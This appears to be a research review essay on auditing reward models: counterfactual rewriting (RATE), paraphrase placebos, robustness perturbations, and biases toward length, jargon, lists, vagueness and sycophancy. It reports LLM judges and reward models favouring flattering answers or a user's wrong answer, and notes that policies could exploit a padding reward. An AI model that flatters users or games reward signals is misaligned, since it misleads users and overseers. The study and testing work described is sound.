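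When asked to make a text harder to read, with no instruction about formality, Llama 3.3 70B also made it more formal. If making the text easier to read removes that formality again, a RATE audit of complexity will count the reward for formality as a reward for complexity. Chang and colleagues tried different prompts on a smaller Llama model, and explicitly telling it to change nothing else didn't solve the problem.

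The figure of 0.718 probably overstates the danger for RATE. Each request was for three changes at once, each of a specified size, while Reber and colleagues requested one change without specifying its size. Still, one of the attributes they audited was complexity, which is closely related to reading difficulty, where the unrequested formality appeared.

### When polish and the attribute interact

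The other assumption fails if the attribute adds more to the score in well-written text than in sloppy text. Here are the scores a hypothetical reward model gives to four versions of one answer.

| | Original wording | Polished wording |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0 | 0.5 |
| Complex | 0.2 | 1.5 |

Complexity adds 0.2 points in the original wording and 1.0 in the polished wording. If the rewriter polishes everything it rewrites, both of RATE's rewrites are polished, and the estimate is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0. That's five times the effect in the original responses, which are the ones the auditor set out to study. Again, a larger sample doesn't help, because the estimate still converges to 1.0.

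Rewriting twice correctly measures the effect of complexity on the reward for text that GPT-4o has polished. Rewriting once gives 1.5 if the original was simple (polished and complex, minus unpolished and simple) and −0.3 if it was complex. Neither value is the effect of complexity for polished or unpolished text.

Whether this matters depends on why you are doing the audit. If you want to predict what training will reinforce, the effect on polished text could be the more useful figure, because a policy's prose may already look a lot like GPT-4o's. That effect would be the wrong figure to use for deciding whether a reward model judges people's own writing fairly.

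### When the second rewrite can't undo the first

The proof also assumes that a rewrite labeled "helpful" really is helpful. Some of the samples that Reber and colleagues print show how this can fail. In one, a user asks for hit songs from the early 2000s, and the original response lists five songs with artists and chart positions. GPT-4o makes it unhelpful by reducing it to a single sentence that says here are some songs from the 2000s. When GPT-4o then has to make that sentence helpful, it adds a friendly opening and says that the user might enjoy exploring the songs, but it still doesn't list any.

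ArmoRM scores the original text 0.102, the first rewrite 0.059 and the second rewrite 0.068. The estimated effect of helpfulness is therefore 0.043 with one rewrite (0.102 − 0.059) and 0.009 with two (0.068 − 0.059). The second estimate measures the effect of a friendlier sentence instead, so the first is surely closer to the truth here.

The same problem appears among eight other randomly chosen responses that the paper prints from this experiment. Seven of them were originally helpful, and for those seven the effect of helpfulness averages 0.038 with one rewrite and almost exactly zero with two. In one, GPT-4o reduces a summary of treatments for anxiety to a remark that there are pills and talking. When told to make this remark helpful, it asks for more details about the pills. Seven responses are far too few for a reliable estimate, and some of the difference between the two averages may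 be polish that RATE is right to remove. But they suggest that the method can understate the effect of an attribute that a rewriter can remove but not restore.

Part of the problem is that GPT-4o wasn't given the prompt. Reber and colleagues list this as a limitation and say that it may not matter for sentiment or length but could for helpfulness. With the prompt, GPT-4o could at least have written a new list of songs. They also warn that models with safety training tend to avoid making a text less helpful, in which case the rewrite wouldn't make the intended change.

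The rewriter can also change the sentiment too much. HH-RLHF contains many neutral responses, which still have to be labeled positive or negative. One response labeled negative describes bouillabaisse as a great example of a seafood soup. GPT-4o's positive rewrite calls it a wonderful example, and when GPT-4o rewrites that version to be negative, it becomes a disappointing example. The three versions score 0.100, 0.102 and 0.051, respectively. Comparing the original with the first rewrite measures the effect of going from mild approval to enthusiasm, which is only 0.002 points, while comparing the two rewrites measures the effect of going from disappointment to enthusiasm, which is 0.051 points. In another sample, a neutral question about folding clothes so that they are always the same size is rewritten to ask about folding them so that they are "annoyingly the same size".

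Reber and colleagues look for problems like these by reading samples, and they recommend using attributes that are well defined for the whole dataset. Reading works fairly well for checking that the target attribute changed, but less well for finding off-target changes, which can be small and spread over thousands of texts. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that rewrite quality has no ground truth, so an auditor can't check GPT-4o's rewrites against a set of correct ones.

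### Tests where the answer is known

Since nobody knows the true effect of helpfulness on a real reward model, Reber and colleagues also set up cases in which the true effect should be obvious. In one, the attribute is whether a film review begins with a vowel, which should have about zero effect on a sensible reward model's scores. But the reviews that begin with a vowel also contain words with scrambled letters, such as "moive" and "teh", which lower their scores.

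Comparing averages wrongly attributes the effect of typos to the opening vowel. Rewriting once does the same, because GPT-4o corrects typos while it changes the opening. With two rewrites, the estimate is close to zero. The ten short samples that the paper prints from this experiment show the same pattern. For the three reviews that begin with a vowel, the average effect is −0.021 with one rewrite and 0.0001 with two. For comparison, the ten original reviews score between 0.05 and 0.10.

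A longer sample shows that the rewriter doesn't have to fix everything. GPT-4o corrected the first sentence of a review and left more than twenty typos in the rest. The original scored 0.052 and both rewrites scored 0.062. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of −0.010, while comparing the two rewrites gives practically zero because they contain the same remaining typos.

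This is good evidence that the cancellation works when the rewriter makes the same off-target changes in both directions. But typo correction is an easy case, and the experiment doesn't test features like headings.

Another test uses the sentiment classifier from the earlier example, which should respond very little to review length. The length effect estimated by comparing averages grew as long reviews became more likely to be positive, but RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

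Reber and colleagues repeated the exercise with helpfulness on ArmoRM, using 5,148 responses from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for helpfulness, complexity and other qualities. They made helpful responses increasingly likely to be complex. As they did so, the estimate from comparing averages rose steadily, while the estimates from one rewrite and from two stayed nearly constant. The estimate from two rewrites varied less than the estimate from one.

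It makes sense that a single rewrite does well here. A rewriter that changes helpfulness while leaving complexity mostly alone already controls for complexity, whatever the mix of responses. These datasets also contained equal numbers of responses with and without the attribute, so any polish the rewriter adds equally to every response cancels out in the overall figure.

Another weakness of the HelpSteer test is that nobody knows the true effect. Reber and colleagues expected a positive effect that would stay the same as the mix changed, and found one, but a method with a fixed error would pass too. For example, the rewriter that adds headings would give a length effect of 0.3 for every mix of responses. The vowel and classifier tests are more convincing because their estimates had to be close to a particular number.

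### Length bias, and a reward model built to remove it

Reber and colleagues then applied RATE to reward models that did well on RewardBench, a standard benchmark. They used film reviews from IMDB, explanations from ELI5 (a collection of answers to questions on Reddit) and responses from HelpSteer, and reported the effects in standard deviations.

People have long suspected that reward models, including FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, favour long responses. Comparing the average scores of long and short responses shows a large effect for this model, but RATE shows a much smaller one. Reber and colleagues suggest that earlier evaluations overstated the model's length bias because long responses tend to differ from short ones in other ways that the model scores highly. If the same holds for other reward models, their measured length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation.

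On ELI5, Reber and colleagues found very different length effects with one rewrite and with two. Their paper prints eight random examples with scores from ArmoRM. With one rewrite, the longer version scores higher in all eight, by an average of 0.019. With two, it scores higher in five, and the average difference is 0.002. A harmless rewording could easily change the score by at least that much.

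An example from ELI5 shows why the results differ. The question is why it feels good to shake your arms and legs after stretching. The original answer has about 70 words, some of them awkward, and scores 0.113. GPT-4o's longer version has nearly 120 words and scores 0.127. GPT-4o then shortens that version to a tidy answer of under 60 words, which scores 0.138. Comparing the longer version with the original (one rewrite) gives a length effect of +0.013, while comparing it with the shortened version (two rewrites) gives −0.011.

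Part of the explanation is probably that the single rewrite confounded length with good prose. But GPT-4o also lengthened the answer with words that added hardly any information. It told the reader that shaking your limbs means "engaging in an action" that eases stress, and it repeated at the end that this is why you feel better after a stretch. To shorten the answer, it cut all of that.

RATE's length effect is therefore mostly the effect of padding, because the rewriter is told to make the text longer and change nothing else. Long responses in a real dataset are often long because they contain more steps, examples or caveats. A reward model could reward that content and penalize padding, and then both measurements would be right. I would call the difference between them confounding only if the question is whether the reward model rewards length itself. That is what most people mean by length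 bias, so the result still counts against the stronger claims about FsfairX.

Later work has not settled the question. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, by Kim, Oh and Lee, treats length bias as a real fault and uses counterfactual pairs to train it out of reward models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) still measures length bias as a correlation between length and reward, which can be confounded in the same way.

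The RATE audit also covered OffsetBias, a reward model that the games company NCSoft built to correct several reported biases in FsfairX, including the one towards length. By RATE's estimates, OffsetBias no longer had the remaining length effect, but it had an unintended new penalty for complexity. ArmoRM also had little length bias, and it didn't penalise complexity. Some overcorrection would be unsurprising if the bias NCSoft was correcting was smaller than it looked, though the audit doesn't show that this caused the penalty.

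One of the HelpSteer responses is the single word "Drama". GPT-4o's complex version begins "Drama, in its myriad forms and multifaceted expressions", and ArmoRM's score falls from 0.098 to 0.068. In another sample, an advertisement that offered online gambling as a fun way to spend your free time now addresses readers who are contemplating an exhilarating avenue for their leisure. A reward model that gives this sort of writing a lower score may be penalising pomposity, and might not penalise a response that is complex because its subject is complex. An auditor could check this by repeating the test with an instruction to add technical detail in plain language.

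Reber and colleagues also leave open how these effects carry over to a policy. RATE measures how a score changes when a rewriter edits responses in a fixed dataset, but a policy in training can produce responses very different from those in the dataset. The size of an effect may therefore poorly predict what the policy will learn. Even a small reward for length could have large consequences, because adding words is much easier for a policy than getting more answers right.

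## How much scores move when only the wording changes

Double rewriting does not measure how much a score changes when a response's wording changes but its attributes don't. An auditor needs that figure because an effect no larger than the one such a rewording produces is weak evidence of a preference.

### Harmless changes to reward model inputs

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, tested ten reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench in December 2024. Seven return a score, and three are language models that choose between two responses. Each RewardBench item has a prompt, a better response and a worse one, and accuracy is the share of items on which the model prefers the better one. Wu and colleagues measured accuracy before and after making 28 kinds of changes that shouldn't affect which response is better. They usually changed both responses in the same way,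 because a change such as adding quotation marks might justify a lower score for a response but shouldn't affect which one is better if both have them.

Here are some of the results for one scoring model with 8 billion parameters, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2.

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Ten quotation marks on each side of every text | 91% | 92% |
| One random word deleted from each text | 91% | 89% |
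| Typos from neighbouring keys in 30% of words | 91% | 87% |
| Text turned into speech and transcribed again | 91% | 77% |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 70B | 91% | 75% |
| Five round trips through Spanish | 90% | 75% |
| Look-alike characters from other alphabets | 90% | 59% |
| Right and wrong maths answers swap layouts | 95% | 73% |
| "# bad" after every line of code in both responses | 93% | 93% |
| "# bad" after correct code, "# good" after faulty code | 93% | 22% |

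RewardBench's maths problems confound correctness with layout. The correct solution always gives its final answer in a LaTeX box, and the wrong one always gives it under an "# Answer" heading, so a reward model can score well by recognising the layout. Not every model relied on layout. InternLM2-20B-Reward scored 94% with the original layouts and 95% when they were swapped.

Some changes raised accuracy. QRM-Llama3.1-8B rose from 70% to 91% when every line of code in both responses ended in "# bad", a gain that is hard to attribute to good judgement. The reward model with the highest original accuracy lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes.

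The paraphrase result matters most for audits that use rewriters, because rewriters also paraphrase. A fall from 91% to 75% means that at least 16 in every 100 comparisons reversed. Some of those reversals may be legitimate, because Llama could have improved a weak response or made a strong one less clear. Wu and colleagues checked the paraphrases only on a small scale.

Their attempt at a remedy gives a hint about this. They trained a reward model with a penalty for scoring a response $y$ and its paraphrase $\tilde y$ differently:

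$$\big(R(x,y)-s\big)^2+\alpha\big(R(x,y)-R(x,\tilde y)\big)^2,$$

where $s$ is the human rating and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. On ordinary chat items, the loss of accuracy from paraphrasing shrank from 5.0 points to 1.4. On the harder chat items it barely moved, from 6.6 to 6.4, although the losses from other changes roughly halved. One possible reason is that the harder pairs differ in subtle ways that a paraphrase can erase, and no training would fix that.

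Accuracy also understates the problem for an auditor, because counterfactual audits use score differences. Wu and colleagues found that raw scores often changed a lot even when the responses stayed in the same order.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) later used reWordBench to evaluate another training method. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tests newer models, including two from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, but it uses the models' gradients to search for damaging paraphrases. Its results therefore don't show the effect of a typical rewording, which an auditor needs to know. In robotics, *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reworded the instruction a robot was supposed to follow. Some general-purpose models then switched between "success" and "failure" on more than half of the recordings, while dedicated reward models were much steadier.

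### One attribute, many wordings

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) developed a test in *Compared to What?* for separating an attribute's effect from this general sensitivity. They studied how language models answer edited prompts, so their figures don't describe reward models, but the reasoning applies to any model that reads text.

One study used 919 medical exam questions for which the patient's gender is irrelevant. Swapping the gender changed the answer of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model 14.9% of the time, and paraphrasing one sentence changed it 14.1% of the time. The difference is well within chance, so the 14.9% alone is not evidence of gender bias. A 70-billion-parameter model changed 7.4% of its answers after the swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase. That 1.4-point difference was statistically significant, but far smaller than the 7.4% measured from the swap alone.

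An editor can change the gender in a text only by changing its words, by replacing "male" with "female", changing the pronouns or doing both. Epidemiologists call these different versions of one treatment. The effect of gender has a single value only if all versions have the same effect, a condition known as treatment variation irrelevance.

In a reward model audit, the measured effect of politeness depends on how the rewriter makes text polite as well as on the reward model. Suppose a greeting raises the score by 0.6 points, softer commands raise it by 0.1 and an apology lowers it by 0.3. A rewriter that uses the three equally often gives an average effect of 0.13, and one that uses greetings 80% of the time and the others 10% each gives 0.46. Both averages are accurate, even though the reward model is the same.

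Yang and colleagues take three remedies from the literature on causal inference. An auditor can narrow the edit to a single version, such as "begin with 'Hello'", and make claims only about that greeting. Auditors can also try many versions and show that their results agree, or accept an average over versions if they can say when that average is meaningful. Yang and colleagues choose a form of the third remedy and ask whether the edits, as actually worded, change the output more than harmless edits do.

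### The paraphrase as a placebo

For each prompt $p_i$, Yang and colleagues make a targeted version $p_i'$, with the gender swapped for example, and a paraphrase $p_i''$ that keeps the meaning. They measure how far each version moves the model's probabilities for the possible answers, and subtract:

$$\Delta_i = d(p_i,p_i')-d(p_i,p_i'').$$

If the average of $\Delta_i$ is reliably above zero in a paired t-test, the targeted edit has a larger effect than a paraphrase. Another, simpler placebo adds an irrelevant sentence before the prompt, such as one saying that a family member came along to the appointment.

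The paraphrase has to change about as many tokens as the targeted edit it is compared with. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of tokens changed by a paraphrase from 5% to 60%, the share of answers that flipped on one triage question rose from 6% to 14%. An auditor who compared a one-word gender swap with a thorough paraphrase would miss a real effect, or would see a false one if the targeted edit were a thorough rewrite and the paraphrase changed only one word.

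They then revisited MedPerturb, a benchmark of 100 patient descriptions whose creators had reported that gender and writing style influence language models' triage decisions. Four kinds of edit, three questions, two Llama models and five measures gave 120 tests, and 5 were significant after correction. All 5 involved adding expressive language ("really", "very", exclamations) to the descriptions given to the smaller model. Checking only that an effect exceeds the randomness of repeated answers would have been far too lenient, because 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model passed that check, and 12 of those 14 failed when compared with the paraphrases.

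A test this strict might not detect any effect, so Yang and colleagues tried it where the answer is obvious. When the question was "Is this patient male?", swapping the patient's gender flipped 87% of the smaller model's answers, 84 percentage points more than paraphrasing did. Adding one year to the patient's age had almost no more effect than paraphrasing.

The test also revealed a subtle gender bias in two Qwen3 models, which classified the subject of each biography as a professor or a nurse. Swapping the gender changed the larger model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But Yang and colleagues estimated from 4,472 biographies that changing the gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, which multiplies the odds by roughly 0.6. The models usually gave one answer a much higher probability than the other, so this consistent shift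 seldom changed their choice.

### Applying the test to a reward model

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an auditor has a rewriter make each of 100 responses more polite, and the score rises by 0.8 points on average. The rewriter also paraphrases each original response neutrally, changing a similar share of the words, and the score rises by 0.5 points on average. Both shifts vary across responses with a standard deviation of 0.3, and we assume they vary independently.

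A rise of 0.8 in a single response's score proves little. It is one standard deviation above the average shift from a neutral paraphrase, so if the shifts are normally distributed, about 16% of neutral paraphrases raise the score at least that much.

Averaged over the 100 responses, the polite edit raises the score by 0.3 points more than the paraphrase does. The standard deviation of that difference is $\sqrt{0.3^2+0.3^2}\approx0.42$, so the standard error is 0.042 and the 95% interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.38. The polite edits therefore do raise the score more than neutral ones. But an auditor who reported 0.8 points as the effect of politeness would be including 0.5 points that come from rewording by this rewriter.

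All this assumes that the paraphrases raise the score. "A shift of 0.5 on average" could instead mean that half of them raise it by 0.5 and half lower it by 0.5. Their average effect is then zero, so the 0.8 needs no correction, and subtracting the average size of the shifts would wrongly reduce it to 0.3.

Ignoring the direction of score changes can also hide an effect completely. If politeness adds 0.2 points and rewording adds or subtracts 0.5 at random, polite edits change the score by +0.7 or −0.3. The average size of these changes is 0.5, the same as for paraphrases, so comparing average sizes would miss the effect however many responses the auditor used. When direction is included, the changes average +0.2 for polite edits and zero for paraphrases, and with 100 responses that difference is nearly three standard errors.

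Yang and colleagues re-examined DiscrimEval, a set of scenarios in which a model says yes or no to a decision about a person. Describing the person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, a large shift. Yet none of the 14 demographic comparisons passed the paraphrase test. The tests in this case ignored direction and used only 70 scenarios, so they could have missed a consistent shift in one direction if paraphrases caused shifts of similar size in both directions. Yang and colleagues describe such results as a failure to distinguish the edit from a paraphrase, not necessarily as the absence of an effect.

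The better comparison, which keeps the sign of each score change, is easy with reward models because they give each response a number. Matching the size of the edits is harder. When a targeted edit changed more than 20% of the tokens, only 22% of Yang and colleagues' paraphrases came within half a percentage point of that share, and the rest changed too few tokens. Rewrites of whole responses are often that extensive, and many of Jiang and colleagues' attribute edits seem to have been. Paraphrases used as a baseline for such edits would probably change too little, making the attributes look more influential than they are.

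### What the placebo adds to double rewriting

Rewriting twice would already remove the upward shift of 0.5 in the example. The auditor uses the paraphrases to measure how much scores vary when nothing relevant changes, and can then judge whether a small effect, or a large effect in a single response, is unusual.

Paraphrases can also test RATE's double rewrite. The auditor has the rewriter paraphrase each response, then paraphrase the result, and subtracts the first paraphrase's score from the second's. If the rewriter behaves as the method assumes, the average difference is zero. If it is 0.1, the second pass is polishing the text further and raising its score. RATE's estimate would then be about 0.1 too high for responses that originally had the attribute and 0.1 too low for the others, because RATE subtracts the first rewrite's score from the second's for the first group and does the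 reverse for the others.

Neither technique detects a change that the rewriter makes only when it changes the attribute, such as adding headings when it lengthens a response. Neutral paraphrases wouldn't contain those headings, so a reward for headings would still look like a reward for length. Even if changing the attribute moves the score more than a paraphrase does, different wordings of the attribute might give different results. To check this, the auditor has to vary the instruction or the rewriter.

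If a paraphrase accidentally changes the meaning, the baseline becomes too large and real effects may not exceed it. Both the placebo and the targeted edit therefore depend on how well language models follow instructions about what not to change.

### When people check the rewrites

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026, *UNMASK*) had a person check such edits in a study of text classifiers. GPT-4o removed a suspicious surface feature, such as a negation word, while trying to preserve the correct label. A short script checked that the feature was gone, and a second model, Qwen3-32B, checked that the label was still correct. If an edit failed, GPT-4o tried again with feedback.

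A graduate-level reviewer then read 100 accepted edits. The label still applied in 94, and the feature was gone in 98. The label still applied in 49 of 50 online comments, which were classified as toxic or not, and in 45 of 50 sentence pairs, which were classified by whether one sentence follows from the other. The five failures among the sentence pairs were subtle, such as "never" becoming "rarely", and all of them would have passed under a more lenient reading.

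These are good results, but they come from one reviewer and from edits that had already passed two automatic checks. An auditor who uses a rewriter's first attempt should expect worse results. The review was also narrower than a reward model audit requires, because a toxic comment can stay toxic while its length, tone and grammar all change. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that an edit can't keep every other property of a text the same.

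An earlier benchmark, *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues, 2022), also used edits written by people. It started with 2,299 OpenTable restaurant reviews. Crowdworkers were asked to change what a review said about the food, service, ambiance or noise and leave the rest as it was. Their edits brought the collection to 15,089 texts. Five other workers labelled each text, and the majority label matched the intended one for 99% of the edited aspects.

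Even so, the workers often had to rewrite much of a review to change one aspect, so their edits may have changed other things too. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) calls these edits "approximate counterfactuals".

CEBaB includes a human rating of every version, which most rewriting audits lack. Changing the food from bad to good raised people's overall rating by 1.84 stars on average, and doing the same for noise raised it by 0.72. The predictions of a BERT classifier trained on these ratings moved by 1.90 and 0.75 stars, about as much as people's ratings did.

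## Testing known biases against human judgement

A reward model's preference is a bias only if people wouldn't endorse it, so an auditor needs people to judge the same texts the reward model scored. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) collected these judgements in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* for five common habits of language models: writing too much, overusing lists, using jargon, agreeing with the user and being vague.

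### Building the pairs

The researchers used 100 questions for each habit. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For sycophancy, they generated questions that contain an opinion, such as that modern art is just lazy. For vagueness, they used questions about language technology, most of them written by people for an earlier dataset.

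GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote its answer to exaggerate the habit, then rewrote the result to remove the habit. The audit compares the two rewrites, following RATE's double-rewrite method. Unlike in the RATE study, GPT-4o saw the question each time.

| Habit | First rewrite | Second rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Length | make it longer, change nothing else | make it shorter, change nothing else |
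| Structure | make it more structured, change nothing else | remove language that agrees with the user |
| Jargon | use technical terms for expert readers | use everyday words |
| Sycophancy | validate the user's view and mirror their wording | remove language that agrees with the user |
| Vagueness | mention more aspects, with little detail on any | go deeper into the most relevant aspect |

The second instruction for structure is probably a copying error in the paper's appendix. If GPT-4o had followed it, both texts would have kept their lists, and the strong preferences reported below would be hard to explain.

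The printed examples also change things other than the attribute being tested. The length example expands a ten-word sentence about the benefits of exercise into one that also recommends 30 minutes of jogging or cycling a day and mentions cortisol, which adds information and jargon as well as words. In the vagueness example, the specific answer is prose, while the vague answer goes through a series of labelled topics, much like a list. Rewriting twice doesn't cancel changes like these, because GPT-4o makes them in only one direction.

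Unlike in RATE, every answer is also rewritten in the same order, with the exaggerated version first and the plain one second. Any extra polish from the second rewrite would favour the plain version and make a preference for the exaggerated one look weaker than it is.

### Skew and miscalibration

Let $\Delta_i$ be the score of the exaggerated version minus the score of the plain version for question $i$, and let $h_i$ be 1 if most people preferred the exaggerated version and 0 otherwise. The two measures are

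$$\mathrm{Skew}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\Delta_i>0],\qquad \mathrm{Miscalibration}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|\,\mathbf{1}[\Delta_i>0]-h_i\,\big|.$$

Skew is how often the model prefers the exaggerated version, and miscalibration is how often its choice differs from the human majority. A model can have the same skew as the human majority and still be miscalibrated. If each prefers the exaggerated version in five pairs out of ten, both have a skew of 50%, but miscalibration is 0% if the model picks the same five pairs as the majority and 100% if it picks the other five.

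Three people judged each pair. Crowdworkers in the United States and Britain judged the pairs for four of the habits. Judging vagueness needed expert knowledge, so three of the paper's authors did it. They knew what the test was for and could probably recognise the vague versions.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models with between 2 and 27 billion parameters. All four were trained on the same preference dataset, published by Skywork, so their agreement is weak evidence about reward models in general.

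The reward models' strongest preference of the five was for the structured version, which they chose 89.5% of the time. People chose it about as often, and the models disagreed with them in only 12.6% of cases. The models chose the version with jargon 47.5% of the time, which is close to even but more than twice the human rate of 20.9%. They preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. They preferred the vague version about 61% of the time, far more often than people did. They chose the agreeable version slightly less often than people, who chose it about half the time.

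Miscalibration averaged 39.4% across the five habits and was above 50% for jargon and vagueness. If two judges chose jargon independently, one 47.5% of the time and the other 20.9%, they would disagree on about 49% of pairs. So the reward models were no better than chance at picking the pairs where people liked jargon.

The human votes are less reliable than these percentages suggest. The paper reports an agreement score that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. Three people choosing at random between two responses would be unanimous a quarter of the time and average 75%. The option to vote for a tie lowers that figure slightly. The real votes averaged 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy, so for these two biases they contain hardly any information about the pairs in which people preferred the exaggerated version. No reward model can reliably match random votes,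 so much of the 40.6% miscalibration on sycophancy may be noise.

This problem affects the skew comparison less, because people clearly leaned towards the shorter answers overall, even if they didn't agree on which ones. Agreement was higher for jargon (77.3%), structure (80.7%) and vagueness (85.7%).

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. These judges were much more sycophantic than the reward models, choosing the agreeable version roughly 75% to 85% of the time.

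### Looking for the source in the training data

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork data to find out where the preferences came from. When only one of the two responses had a list, annotators chose that response 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% when only one had jargon. A reward model trained on these choices could learn to reward both lists and jargon.

Bharadwaj and colleagues correlated how much of each habit a response showed with whether it was chosen. On the rewritten pairs, the average correlation was −0.12 for people's votes and +0.36 for the reward models' choices. They conclude that training turns small patterns in the data into much stronger preferences.

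The training labels explain the models' bias toward structure well and their bias toward jargon reasonably well, although annotators may have chosen some of the responses with lists because they were better in other ways. The labels explain the biases toward length and vagueness less well, because the correlation in the training data was close to the one in people's votes on the rewritten pairs, and people voted against the longer and vaguer versions. The labels don't seem to have directly taught the models to reward vagueness.

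The layout of the vague rewrites may partly explain why reward models favour them. A reward model that had learned to reward lists would give a higher score to a vague answer that goes through labelled topics, even if it didn't reward vagueness itself. Asking GPT-4o for vague answers in plain prose would test this.

### Using right answers in place of votes

*One Bias After Another*, by Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, mostly uses questions with known answers. If a reward model scores a wrong answer above the right one because the right one is wordy or hesitant, human raters aren't needed to establish that this is a fault.

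They audited five reward models: three from the newer Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one from AllenAI, and the older DeBERTa model from OpenAssistant that Jiang and colleagues called v2.

| Reward model | Effect of verbosity on accuracy | Agrees with a wrong user | Accuracy lost to hedging | Gap between first and last option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 points | 63% | 9.4 points | 37.2 points |
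| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | −11.8 | 43% | 30.6 | 4.4 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | −13.9 | 24% | 23.1 | 7.5 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | −7.5 | 31% | 27.1 | 24.3 |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | −25.0 | 58% | 22.6 | 18.2 |

To test for verbosity bias, Fein and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solve school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. They kept one right solution (171 words on average) and one wrong solution (184 words) to each problem, then had the same model expand the right one to an average of 477 words. An unbiased reward model should pick the right solution over the wrong one equally often whether the right one is concise or verbose. DeBERTa picked it 49.5% of the time when it was concise, no better than guessing, and 83.7% of the time when it was verbose. The four newer models picked the right solution less often when it was verbose.

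The sycophancy test used only questions that the reward model got right on their own, and added a suggested answer to the user's message. The table shows how often the model then preferred a wrong answer that the user had suggested.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested sycophancy as a flattering manner, while Fein and colleagues tested it as giving in to the user on a fact. A reward model's preference for flattery can be no stronger than people's, and the model can still give a higher score to a response that abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees with it.

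Some of the errors may have nothing to do with agreeing with the user. When the user suggested the right answer, DeBERTa preferred it only 60% of the time, although it had previously got all these questions right. Evidently almost any change to the prompt can alter its choices. Adding a neutral sentence to the user's message would measure this effect, just as paraphrases do for rewrites. The concern is smaller for AllenAI's model, which agreed with correct suggestions 99.6% of the time and with wrong ones 58% of the time.

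The hedging test puts "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before an answer. When the right answer had this opening and the wrong one didn't, accuracy fell by 22.6 points on average. The reward models also usually scored the confident version higher when both versions were wrong, which is harder to defend. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, the Skywork Llama model scored the hedged wrong answer higher only 2.4% of the time, but on the PlausibleQA dataset, AllenAI's model did so 62.6% of the time.

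For answer order, the last column shows how much accuracy on maths questions changed when the user's message listed the right answer first instead of last. DeBERTa favoured the last option, while the other four models favoured the first. The gap was usually smaller outside maths. For the Skywork Llama model, it fell from 24 points on maths questions to 1.8 points on MMLU.

The tests of sycophancy, hedging and answer order use fixed templates instead of a rewriter, so the auditor chooses every change to the text. However, each result applies only to the wording tested.

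### Preferring one language model's style

Fein and colleagues also asked whether reward models give higher scores to text that resembles a particular language model's writing. They measured resemblance with the probability that a language model $m$ assigns to a response $y$:

$$s_m(y\mid x)=\frac{\log P_m(y\mid x)}{\mathrm{bytes}(y)},\qquad \Delta s_m=s_m-\operatorname*{median}_{k\neq m}s_k.$$

Dividing by the number of bytes makes long and short texts comparable. Subtracting the median for the other models removes the effect of anything that makes a text probable under all models, such as common words. A high $\Delta s_m$ therefore means that the text is unusually probable under $m$ compared with the other models.

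Researchers correlated $\Delta s_m$ with each reward model's scores, using ten language models and 4,800 responses to real user prompts. The average absolute correlation was only about 0.1. But all five reward models tended to give higher scores to text resembling Qwen2.5 7B Instruct's, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37.

These are correlations across a dataset, so they may be confounded. Text that resembles Qwen's may also be clearer or better organised. Resemblance to the old Llama 2 7B correlated at −0.21 with the Skywork Llama model's scores, possibly just because Llama 2 writes worse answers.

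If even part of the effect is real, it matters for any audit that uses a language model as its rewriter. Suppose politeness has no effect on a reward model's scores, but text written entirely in the rewriter's style gets an extra 0.4 points. A person's answer scores 1.0 and the rewriter's polite version scores 1.4, so an audit with one rewrite would wrongly attribute the 0.4-point difference to politeness. With two rewrites, both texts are in the rewriter's style and score 1.4, so the error disappears.

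But that only works if both rewrites contain the same amount of the rewriter's style. If the first pass rewords 60% of the answer and the second brings the total to 90%, style adds 0.24 points to the polite version and 0.36 to the plain one. The audit then reports a 0.12-point penalty for politeness, even if politeness has no effect on the score. Tests of length are especially prone to this error, because every sentence the rewriter adds is in its own style.

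Fein and colleagues couldn't measure this problem for OpenAI's models because their method requires the probabilities of every token. Its size is therefore unknown for GPT-4o, the most common rewriter, which Jiang, Reber and Bharadwaj and their colleagues used in their audits. The audit by Bharadwaj and colleagues is partly protected because GPT-4o also wrote the original answers. Other auditors could repeat part of their audit with a rewriter from a different model family and see whether the effects change.

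### Do the length results disagree?

Reber and colleagues suggested that length bias may be mainly an artefact of comparing averages. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models prefer longer answers much more often than people do, and Fein and colleagues found that newer reward models penalise verbosity. The three studies tested different reward models and measured different things, so their results can't strictly contradict each other.

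| Measurement | What changes with length | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RATE's double rewrite | mostly padding | a small effect for FsfairX |
| *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* | padding and some added facts | longer answer wins 60.1% of the time, against 33.7% with people |
| *One Bias After Another*, maths test | explanation and context added to a right answer | accuracy rises by 34 points for DeBERTa and falls by 8 to 25 for the others |
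| *One Bias After Another*, correlation across prompts | anything that goes with length, including the question | +0.27 to +0.61 |
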